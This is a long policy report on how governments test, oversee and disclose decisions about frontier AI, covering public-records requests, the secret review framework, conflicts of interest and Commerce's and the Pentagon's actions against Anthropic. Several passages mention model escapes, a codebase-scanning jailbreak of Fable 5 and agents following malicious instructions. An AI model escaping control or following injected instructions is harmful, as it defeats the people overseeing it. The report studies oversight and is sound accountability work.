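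Suppose the first incident report lists four incidents that the office reviewed in 2026, three of them involving internal use and none causing a death. Readers would learn that developers do file reports, and they could compare the number with next year's. They couldn't tell whether one company was responsible for all four incidents, whether the incidents were reported on time, or what officials did about them. If the number doubled the next year, the models might have become more dangerous, or companies might be reporting more honestly. The office also counts only incidents it has reviewed, so a backlog would make the year look safer.

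It would be more revealing if the office counted no incidents. OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 escapes, so a count of zero would presumably mean that developers were reading the definition as excluding such escapes, and legislators would have good reason to rewrite it.

SB 53 exempts only some records from disclosure, so a requester can still ask for officials' calendars, their emails with developers about how to interpret the law, and the office's instructions for reviewing reports. Other exemptions may cover parts of these records, but the state has to justify each exemption it claims.

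### A request for a federal testing agreement

The federal testing centre, which was still called CAISI when it signed most of its agreements, has described them only in general terms. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. These descriptions do not cover how much time testers get or whether a developer can block publication of a bad result.

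A journalist can use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public-records law, to ask NIST for its agreement with Anthropic, and she doesn't have to give a reason. She should ask for both the original and the renegotiated version, and for any part that NIST can release if it won't release the whole.

NIST has 20 working days to decide on a request, and can take ten more in unusual circumstances. A decision on a request received on 4 January 2027 would be due by 2 February, or by 17 February with the extension. Agencies often miss these deadlines, and a requester can then go to court without first appealing to the agency, as the watchdog American Oversight did in a case about federal data.

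NIST's most likely ground for refusal is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Courts used to ask whether publication was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Anthropic could probably meet that test for much of what it tells the centre.

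The journalist has two decent replies. Exemption 4 covers only information the government obtained from someone outside it, and NIST's own promises in the agreement don't obviously qualify. Congress also changed the law in 2016 so that an agency must reasonably foresee harm from disclosure before withholding information. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that for Exemption 4 this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. It is hard to see how a rival would profit from learning that testers get three weeks with a model. A description of how Anthropic secures its servers could cause such harm, but NIST could black it out.

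She would have a harder time getting the test results. After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, a passengers' group asked for the documents the Federal Aviation Administration had used to clear the plane to fly again. The agency refused, although aviation officials had publicly promised transparency. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2023 because Boeing had kept the information private and the agency had assured the company of confidentiality. If the centre's agreement is formally a cooperative research agreement, a separate statute can also allow the government to withhold some commercially valuable results for up to five years.

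Exemption 5 protects internal advice and drafts that officials write before a decision. It could cover a memo in which NIST's staff argue over whether to let Anthropic review their findings. It shouldn't cover the signed agreement, because that is final and NIST has already shared it with Anthropic.

Anthropic could object before any release and sue to prevent it. If NIST refused the request, the journalist would have at least 90 days to appeal within the Commerce Department, which would then have 20 working days to decide. After that she could sue. A judge would consider the question afresh, and the government would have to justify each exemption it claimed. The law favours her at that stage, but she may need a lawyer, and the case may take a long time.

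### The secret review framework

The nonprofit Protect Democracy has used the law to request a closely related document, the framework under which the government reviews frontier models before release. On 7 August 2026 it asked four federal agencies for the framework, its participants and its legal basis. El-Mallawany, who filed the requests, describes the agencies' responses in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days. The White House science office told her it couldn't accept requests as attachments and asked her to paste the text into an email. By 1 September the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau hadn't acknowledged the requests, and Protect Democracy sued.

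The government then moved faster, releasing 132 pages within two weeks. Marcus (2026) called the disclosure "very partly" revealing in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy agreed to narrow its request, but Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), citing the government's letter, reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found.

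The government withheld the seven-page framework partly under Exemption 1, which applies only to properly classified information. Yet according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a White House official conceded in August that the framework was unclassified, and said of unclassified things in general that officials weren't going to "broadcast them to everyone". Either the official was wrong or someone classified the framework later. A court should ask who classified it and when.

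TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* notes that some of the tests themselves may contain classified information, which gives the White House a better argument for withholding them. But Protect Democracy explicitly excluded the classified benchmarks and thresholds from its request.

Most of the other records are emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government claims Exemption 4 because it drew the names from the companies' confidential customer lists. A company can fairly keep its full customer list secret, but government officials chose which customers got early access, and outsiders can't check for favouritism without knowing whom they chose.

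The only record the government offered on the framework's legal authority is a draft of the executive order from nine days before Trump signed it. Exemption 5 often protects drafts from disclosure. But if officials have no final document explaining their authority, Congress should ask them to write one.

The refusal was still informative because the government had to list what it was withholding. The emails about trusted partners begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, 31 July, so officials were choosing who got early access before they had finished the rules, or at least the version they listed. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

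### The same request in other places

A requester elsewhere would usually do better to ask for the local equivalent of the US federal agreement. California has no reason to hold the federal agreement unless a developer or a federal agency sent it a copy. In Britain, a requester could ask the science and technology department for the AI Security Institute's agreement with Anthropic, and in Brussels she could ask for the AI Office's letters to the company.

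| | First decision due | Can the public interest outweigh commercial harm? | What to do after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 20 working days, plus 10 in unusual circumstances | Not under Exemption 4 | Appeal to the agency, then sue |
| California | 10 days, plus up to 14 | Sometimes | Sue; the state pays her lawyers if she wins |
| UK | 20 working days, longer if the department is weighing the public interest | Yes | Ask for an internal review, then complain to the Information Commissioner |
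| EU | 15 working days, plus up to 15 | Yes | Ask the Commission to reconsider, then go to the EU's General Court or the Ombudsman |

British law looks the most promising for obtaining an agreement. The department would have to show that any harm to Anthropic's business outweighed the public interest in disclosure. It might also claim that the agreement was confidential information from another party, but in 2006 a tribunal rejected that argument for a contract between Ryanair and an airport owned by Derry City Council. The tribunal reasoned that a negotiated contract isn't information one side obtained from the other. The Information Commissioner can order disclosure and doesn't charge requesters, so someone without a lawyer has a real chance, though the request could still fail on national security grounds.

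In 2025 *New Scientist* used British freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT conversations that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had held in his official role. Among other things, he had asked which podcasts he should appear on.

### Requests and complaints in Brussels

EU Regulation 1049/2001 gives people a right to documents held by the Commission. In December 2025 a researcher used the website AsktheEU to ask who had taken part in drafting the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and what they had submitted. The Commission extended its deadline from 8 January to 29 January, then missed the new date. On 10 February it proposed that he narrow the request to 15 documents.

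He objected that EU law contains no such limit. The Commission was reasonably concerned about the workload, because the feedback forms he wanted came to 998 documents, and staff might have had to remove personal details from each. He offered to narrow most of this request to the forms on safety and security. The Commission later sent him several messages with attachments. It could have avoided much of the work by telling contributors at the start that it would publish their comments.

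Someone whose request for documents is refused or ignored by the Commission can complain for free to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. Her office can inspect the disputed documents and recommend their release, but it can't order the Commission to do anything. Accountability and transparency made up 38% of the inquiries it opened in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*.

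Complaining to the European Ombudsman can help people get documents, but it is slow. In April 2023 a nongovernmental organisation asked the European Commission for its trade department's correspondence on the proposed AI Act. The Commission identified 14 documents but withheld two of them and parts of two more, arguing that disclosure could harm international relations (European Ombudsman, 2024). After the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, the Commission granted wider access "given the passage of time". The case closed in November 2024, three months after the AI Act became law, so the correspondence could no longer help anyone who wanted to influence the text.

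The Commission may also refuse a whole category of documents without examining each one. It did this when a journalist asked for the risk report the social media company X had filed under the Digital Services Act. Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access* reports that Ombudsman Anjinho found maladministration and told the Commission to assess the report itself, including passages X had blacked out in its published version. The finding concerned a different law, but a requester could cite it if the AI Office refused to consider releasing any part of a developer's safety framework.

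Other complaints concern who writes Europe's AI rules. In June 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged that consultancies helping the Commission with the EU's AI Code had conflicts of interest (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the groups had raised the matter in April and received no answer. The allegation is unproven, but the Commission could have answered it by publishing the consultancies' tasks and declarations of interest.

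It is even harder to find out how the AI Act's technical standards are written. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them, and a civil society group complained that they don't have to publish participants' names or the minutes of meetings, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. In September 2025 the Ombudswoman asked the Commission for documents on how it monitors the work (Anjinho, 2025). Access to this information matters because meeting the standards may in practice be the only affordable way for some companies to comply with the law.

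Complainants can also challenge the rules themselves. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the Code excuses developers from providing energy data that the AI Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*).

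Public-records laws don't help if the record no longer exists. In a case unrelated to AI, someone requested a message sent to the European Commission's president on Signal with disappearing messages switched on. Her office did not address the request for 15 months, and the European Ombudsman couldn't rule out that her phone had deleted the message after the request arrived. Anyone requesting messages should therefore ask early and ask officials in writing to preserve them.

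### What government testers publish

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly published test reports on two models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before or around their release. Since then their practices have diverged. The American centre's most detailed reports in 2025 were about Chinese models. That September it found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on leading American models.

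The centre has often left it to the companies to publish findings about American models. NIST (2025) referred readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic for the security improvements that followed its tests. Those posts are useful, but a company reporting on tests of its own models can choose what to leave out. The centre has since stopped publishing its research.

The UK institute publishes more about the models it tests, including some results on named models, but it also withholds a lot. A May 2024 report used colours in place of the names of five models, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 mostly described trends without identifying which model had produced which result. Readers could learn from these reports how fast AI was improving, but couldn't use them to check a particular system card.

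The two bodies defend confidentiality on similar grounds. Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model, so a developer that fears a damaging report may refuse. Testers might then lose their only chance to find a flaw before release. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted this kind of argument in 1992. It let the nuclear regulator withhold safety reports from a campaign group, partly so that the industry would keep volunteering such information.

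The risk that developers will withdraw from voluntary testing is a good argument for protecting their methods and unfixed flaws, but a much weaker one for hiding the terms of an agreement or the fact that a test took place. Developers gain from government testing because the testers have classified knowledge and the companies can cite the tests in their system cards. If they pulled out over a published summary, they would lose these benefits and give Congress a reason to require testing.

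The American centre seems to publish most freely about models it can download without anyone's permission, which suggests that dependence on developers affects what it publishes. It could reduce the problem by including a minimum level of disclosure in every agreement with a developer. Once a model is on sale, the centre would publish the dates of its tests, the version it tested, any limits on its access, and whether the developer's system card describes the centre's findings fairly. It could keep the details confidential. If developers refused even that, legislators would have a strong case for giving testers a legal right of access.

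### Officials' investments and next jobs

Many testers who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A government that excluded all of these people would have few experts left, so the rules are mostly meant to manage conflicts of interest.

US law makes it a crime for federal officials to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Ethics rules also generally bar them for a year from working on specific matters involving a recent employer. Senior officials file financial disclosures that anyone can request. Most junior staff who must disclose do so confidentially, so the public often can't check the interests of the people who run the tests.

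Two cases involving officials with ties to AI companies ended differently under the Trump administration. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reports that the administration pushed out Collin Burns after four days as director of the testing centre because of his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his equity in the company. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, kept many of his technology investments under ethics waivers. In November 2025, the New York Times counted 708 such investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said that the claim of a conflict was false, that he had followed the rules, and that government service had cost him money.

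Burns had given up his shares and still lost his job, while Sacks sold some holdings but kept other investments in the field he advised on. Their jobs differed, but the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders have reason to ask whether it applied the same standard to both men. It could answer by publishing the ethics advice it received on Burns.

Officials also leave government to join AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly led the US AI Safety Institute when it signed its first agreement with Anthropic, and she joined the company in 2025. Nothing public suggests she favoured Anthropic while in office. Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government on specific matters they worked on substantially, but it generally lets them advise the company behind the scenes.

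Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic in October 2025. The committee that then vetted former ministers' jobs warned that the role could appear to give the company unfair access to government. Sunak told the committee he would advise on global trends, not British policy, and would give his pay to charity. The committee told him not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office, but it could not punish him if he did.

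On 10 September 2026 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the European Commission's choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe as its AI envoy, according to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*. Her organisation, Transparency International EU, was among four that had complained about his possible conflicts of interest, including his position as chairman of a company's supervisory board. An inquiry may clear the officials involved, as when the Ombudsman examined how the Commission had handled a former competition manager's move to a private company, found no maladministration and praised the Commission's checks.

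Agencies could make such checks easier by publishing each senior tester's recent employers, remaining investments and waivers, and the companies whose models that person may not work on. For junior staff, the number who have stepped aside from each company's tests would be enough. When a senior official leaves for a developer, the agency should also publish the date the job talks began, so that outsiders can see which decisions the official made after that.

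## Holding officials to account for decisions made in secret

If an official later takes a job with a developer, outsiders know where to look for bias, but they still have to judge the decisions the official made. Five questions cover most of what matters about any official decision on an AI model:

1. Which law allowed it, and does that law cover everything the official did?
2. What evidence did the official have at the time?
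3. What reasons did the official publish, and how soon?
4. Who pressed for the decision, and what did they stand to gain?
5. Who can reverse it, and how long would that take?

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic is a good case to try them on, because officials volunteered almost none of the answers.

### The order of 12 June

Days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic couldn't separate American users from foreign ones across so many users, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that businesses with Fable built into their software might lose service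 even if all their staff were American.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers military-intelligence uses by a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order covered foreign nationals from every country, and that Lutnick didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models had.

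The Commerce Department's most promising argument is probably that a foreign laboratory could distill Fable, training a copy on its answers, so giving the laboratory access would be somewhat like handing over the technology. The essay replies that a patient engineer can also work backwards from an ordinary program to its source code, yet the export rules don't treat sharing the program with a foreigner in America as an export. Anthropic has weakened its position by often complaining that Chinese laboratories copy its models this way. Even so, Commerce's legal basis looks weak.

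The evidence is harder to assess. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Most of what the public knows about the reason comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The government had given it only verbal evidence. After reviewing a demonstration, Anthropic concluded that the technique had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

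Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but its claim is easy to test. Anyone with the demonstration could try it on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the models Anthropic named.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, gave the government's side at a House budget hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said the federal testing centre was responsible for assessments. If the centre wrote a report on Fable 5, the report's date would show whether the evaluation came before or after the order. Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but he said letters like this one don't need their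 approval.

The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the models' guardrails with the White House before Lutnick sent the letter. Amazon is a big investor in Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models and also makes its own, so it could have been passing on a real security problem, protecting its own interests, or both. Kessler told the committee, "It wasn't based on a phone call," but would neither confirm nor deny the report.

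The export-control statute also makes such an order harder to challenge in court. It exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which people normally sue federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the order a week later, and courts often decline to rule on an order that is no longer in effect.

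Commerce had begun to relent on 26 June, when it let selected companies and government bodies use Mythos 5 again. So the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government trusted those customers.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions in a second letter. The New York Times saw the letter, and Deccan Herald carried the story. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols and standards for these and future models. He reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. In practice, these terms work like the conditions of a licence, and the public should be able to read them in full.

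According to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*, Lutnick also posted on X that his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is an odd word here because the president had signed an order four weeks earlier disclaiming any power to require approval.

| Claim about the order | Where it comes from | Has the government confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|
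| Commerce required a licence from 12 June | Anthropic; Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June | Yes; an official confirmed the letter within a day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) |
| A jailbreak prompted it | Anthropic's understanding | No |
| The jailbreak found only minor flaws | Anthropic | No |
| Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House | The Wall Street Journal | Kessler wouldn't say |
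| No other department reviewed the order | Kessler's testimony | Yes |
| Anthropic made commitments to get the order lifted | Letter seen by The New York Times | In the letter, but not in the part of Lutnick's post that CBS quoted |

### When speed and secrecy are justified

If the jailbreak had been as bad as officials may have feared, it would have given anyone with a Fable account the hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic says Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people. Each day of consultation would have given criminals another day to use the jailbreak, and a public warning would have prompted more of them to look for it. Officials may also have had intelligence that they couldn't share with Anthropic or the public. They didn't need to be sure of the danger, because switching a model off for a weekend does far less harm than a wave of attacks on hospitals. A later finding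 that the jailbreak was harmless wouldn't prove that the order was unreasonable when Lutnick signed it.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects that this order didn't come from a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The case for speed is strong for the first few days and then weakens. Once Anthropic had switched the models off, nobody could use the jailbreak on them. It might still have worked on other companies' models, which is a good reason to withhold the exact method. But Anthropic outlined the technique on the first evening, so after that the government protected very little by refusing to say what kind of risk it had found, who had assessed it, or what Anthropic had to do before it could switch the models back on.

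Aviation law lets the government act first and justify itself soon afterwards. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline at once if it finds an emergency. The airline then has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body, to review whether the emergency exists. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. A similar rule for AI would have given Anthropic an independent ruling by about 19 June, 11 days before Commerce lifted the order. The reviewers would need security clearances and some technical staff, but they could hear the sensitive evidence in private and publish the result.

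Members of both parties asked Kessler why his bureau doesn't write general rules instead of sending private letters to single companies. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials increasingly make major policy through such letters. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. That may be true, but a secret letter is also a form of regulation, and other developers can't follow it because they can't see it.

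### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

In March 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Congress created the label in 2010 because it worried that enemies might sabotage military computer systems through the companies that supply them.

In the contract dispute, the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal paperwork followed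 on 3 March. In a court brief, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive one of the key documents, the determination, until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It won one of them on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and broken the 2010 law (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

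The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo by an under secretary, Emil Michael, dated three days after the public announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and Lin found it undisputed that the company can't access or change them. Michael also wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, two days after the memo's date, he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract.

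To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still have won by showing that it would have done the same anyway. It argued that Anthropic's refusal to accept its terms would have raised the same worry even if Amodei had said nothing in public. Lin wasn't persuaded, because similar restrictions had been in place for two years while the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute became public.

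Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gives the Pentagon's side. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin said the department was free to do, but a poor one for stopping a defence contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

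Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under a 2018 procurement law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only that the decision be reasonable and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority held that the 2018 law, unlike the older one, doesn't require the supplier to be malicious, but the dissenting judge thought it did. The wording gives the majority some support, since the older law refers to sabotage by "an adversary" and the 2018 law to sabotage by "any person".

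The majority's use of the evidence is less convincing. The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's alleged objection to a military operation. According to Lin, the refusals involved a commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix them. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department, before it acted, that the company did not object to the operation. The appeals court also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims, so two courts have now reached opposite conclusions about largely the same events.

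Both cases were unfinished in late November. Axios (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case it had lost, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed this request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

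Until then, the designation under the 2018 law stands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once". Contractors that rely on Claude for federal work face legal risk and disruption whatever the California court decided.

### Criticising an overseer

A developer can criticise the government if it can afford the losses it suffers before a court vindicates it. Anthropic waited 27 days between Trump's announcement and Lin's temporary order blocking the penalties. In that time, more than a hundred business customers asked how dealing with the company might hurt them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and a start-up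 in its position might have failed before its first hearing.

The June order is a more encouraging example. Anthropic criticised it in public within hours and had permission to restore its models 18 days later. Even then it was careful to call the affair a "misunderstanding", and ended by thanking everyone who had worked on bringing the models back. Outsiders shouldn't assume that a developer is happy with its overseer just because it is polite.

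Anthropic could convince Lin that it had faced retaliation mainly because the officials were so open about their feelings. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" on social media, and Michael put his complaints about the press into the official memo. A more discreet official could have sent a letter like Lutnick's, which cited national security without explanation. No public evidence shows that the June order was retaliation, but if it had been, Anthropic would have struggled to prove it.

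Others can speak when a single company is afraid to. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the penalties would discourage debate about AI's risks. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former security officials who had served under both parties told the D.C. Circuit that developers will hesitate to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes. That is the most worrying consequence for safety, since Anthropic was punished over limits it had set because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough.

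### Voluntary arrangements

Executive Order 14409 asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers then choose trusted partners for early access. The order is public, but the government has refused to release the framework that puts it into practice.

The review is voluntary, and developers can legally decline it, but a company that does may then get a letter. When Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers could reasonably take this as a threat.

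The companies have mostly cooperated. OpenAI said in June that it would share GPT-5.6 Sol only with companies the administration had approved. By the end of the month, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to submit its models, and officials were pressing it to start. Officials hadn't yet settled how companies should submit a model or what standard the model had to meet. Until there is a standard, a company can't show that it has met it, so officials have a lot of room to favour one developer over another.

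Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The White House released the text, under which companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". An intelligence chief has the advantage of seeing classified evidence about how foreign governments and criminals use AI, but his staff are used to keeping secrets. The accord gives him no power to fine a company or inspect its offices, and the administration still hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

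Other laws might apply to a company that lies about what it has done under the accord. If a developer told the public that an outside auditor had checked its controls for catastrophic risk when none had, it could violate California's ban on false statements. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers. Neither remedy would help against a company that did nothing and made no claims about it. Clayton could make such inaction harder to hide by publishing the name of each company's auditor, the date of its latest audit and whether his office has read it.

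### Who can make officials answer

No single institution can answer all five questions about an official decision.

| Institution | Power to get evidence | Speed | An AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Can order the government to produce the record behind a decision | 17 days from lawsuit to temporary block; 171 days to a ruling | Anthropic's California case against the Pentagon |
| Legislative committees | Can subpoena papers and witnesses, usually only if the majority agrees | 6 days to a letter; about five weeks to testimony | The June order |
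| Inspectors general | Right to see their own agency's records; can subpoena documents from companies | Usually months or longer | A 2020 audit of how the Pentagon protected its AI data |
| Audit offices | The US Government Accountability Office can demand agency records and sue for them | Often a year or more | A 2023 review of federal agencies' lists of AI uses |
| The press | None beyond public-records requests | 4 days | Bloomberg's publication of the June letter |

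Courts are the best at extracting evidence. Without Anthropic's lawsuit, the public would probably never have seen Michael's memo or his friendly email. But someone with a legal claim has to sue, and judges may defer heavily to officials who cite national security. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war.

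Legislators don't need a legal claim, so they can ask about a decision that was lawful but foolish. Six days after the June order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order. They also offered to hear classified evidence in private, which removed the best excuse for not answering. But a letter from four members can't compel a reply, and the Kessler hearing was about his bureau's budget, so questions about Anthropic had to share the time with questions about other technologies. Democrats will control the committees, and therefore the power to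 issue subpoenas, from January 2027.

An inspector general works inside an agency and reports to both its head and Congress. In 2020, the Pentagon's inspector general found that parts of the military and their contractors hadn't consistently protected the data behind AI projects. Inspectors general can read secret material without publishing it, so they are well suited to reviewing decisions about dangerous models. But the president can remove them. Trump fired about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled the firings illegal but didn't reinstate the inspectors.

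Audit offices are better at finding flaws in how an agency works than at investigating a single decision. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies that listed their AI uses had incomplete or inaccurate entries. It could similarly check whether officials reviewing frontier models applied the same tests to every developer. Its report would come too late to help a company whose model had already been ordered offline, but it might prevent another unfair order.

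The press was fastest in June because someone gave Bloomberg the letter. Reporters depend on such leaks, and the people who leak usually choose what to leave out. A published document is therefore better evidence than a story from unnamed sources, as comparing the text of the letter with the report about Amazon shows.

For the June order, the Commerce Department's inspector general could find out whether a written evaluation of Fable 5 existed before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and could publish the answer without describing the jailbreak. It would be much harder to find out what Jassy said, because he reportedly took his concerns to the White House. The White House has no inspector general of its own and can claim executive privilege against a subpoena, so a committee might do better to ask Amazon.
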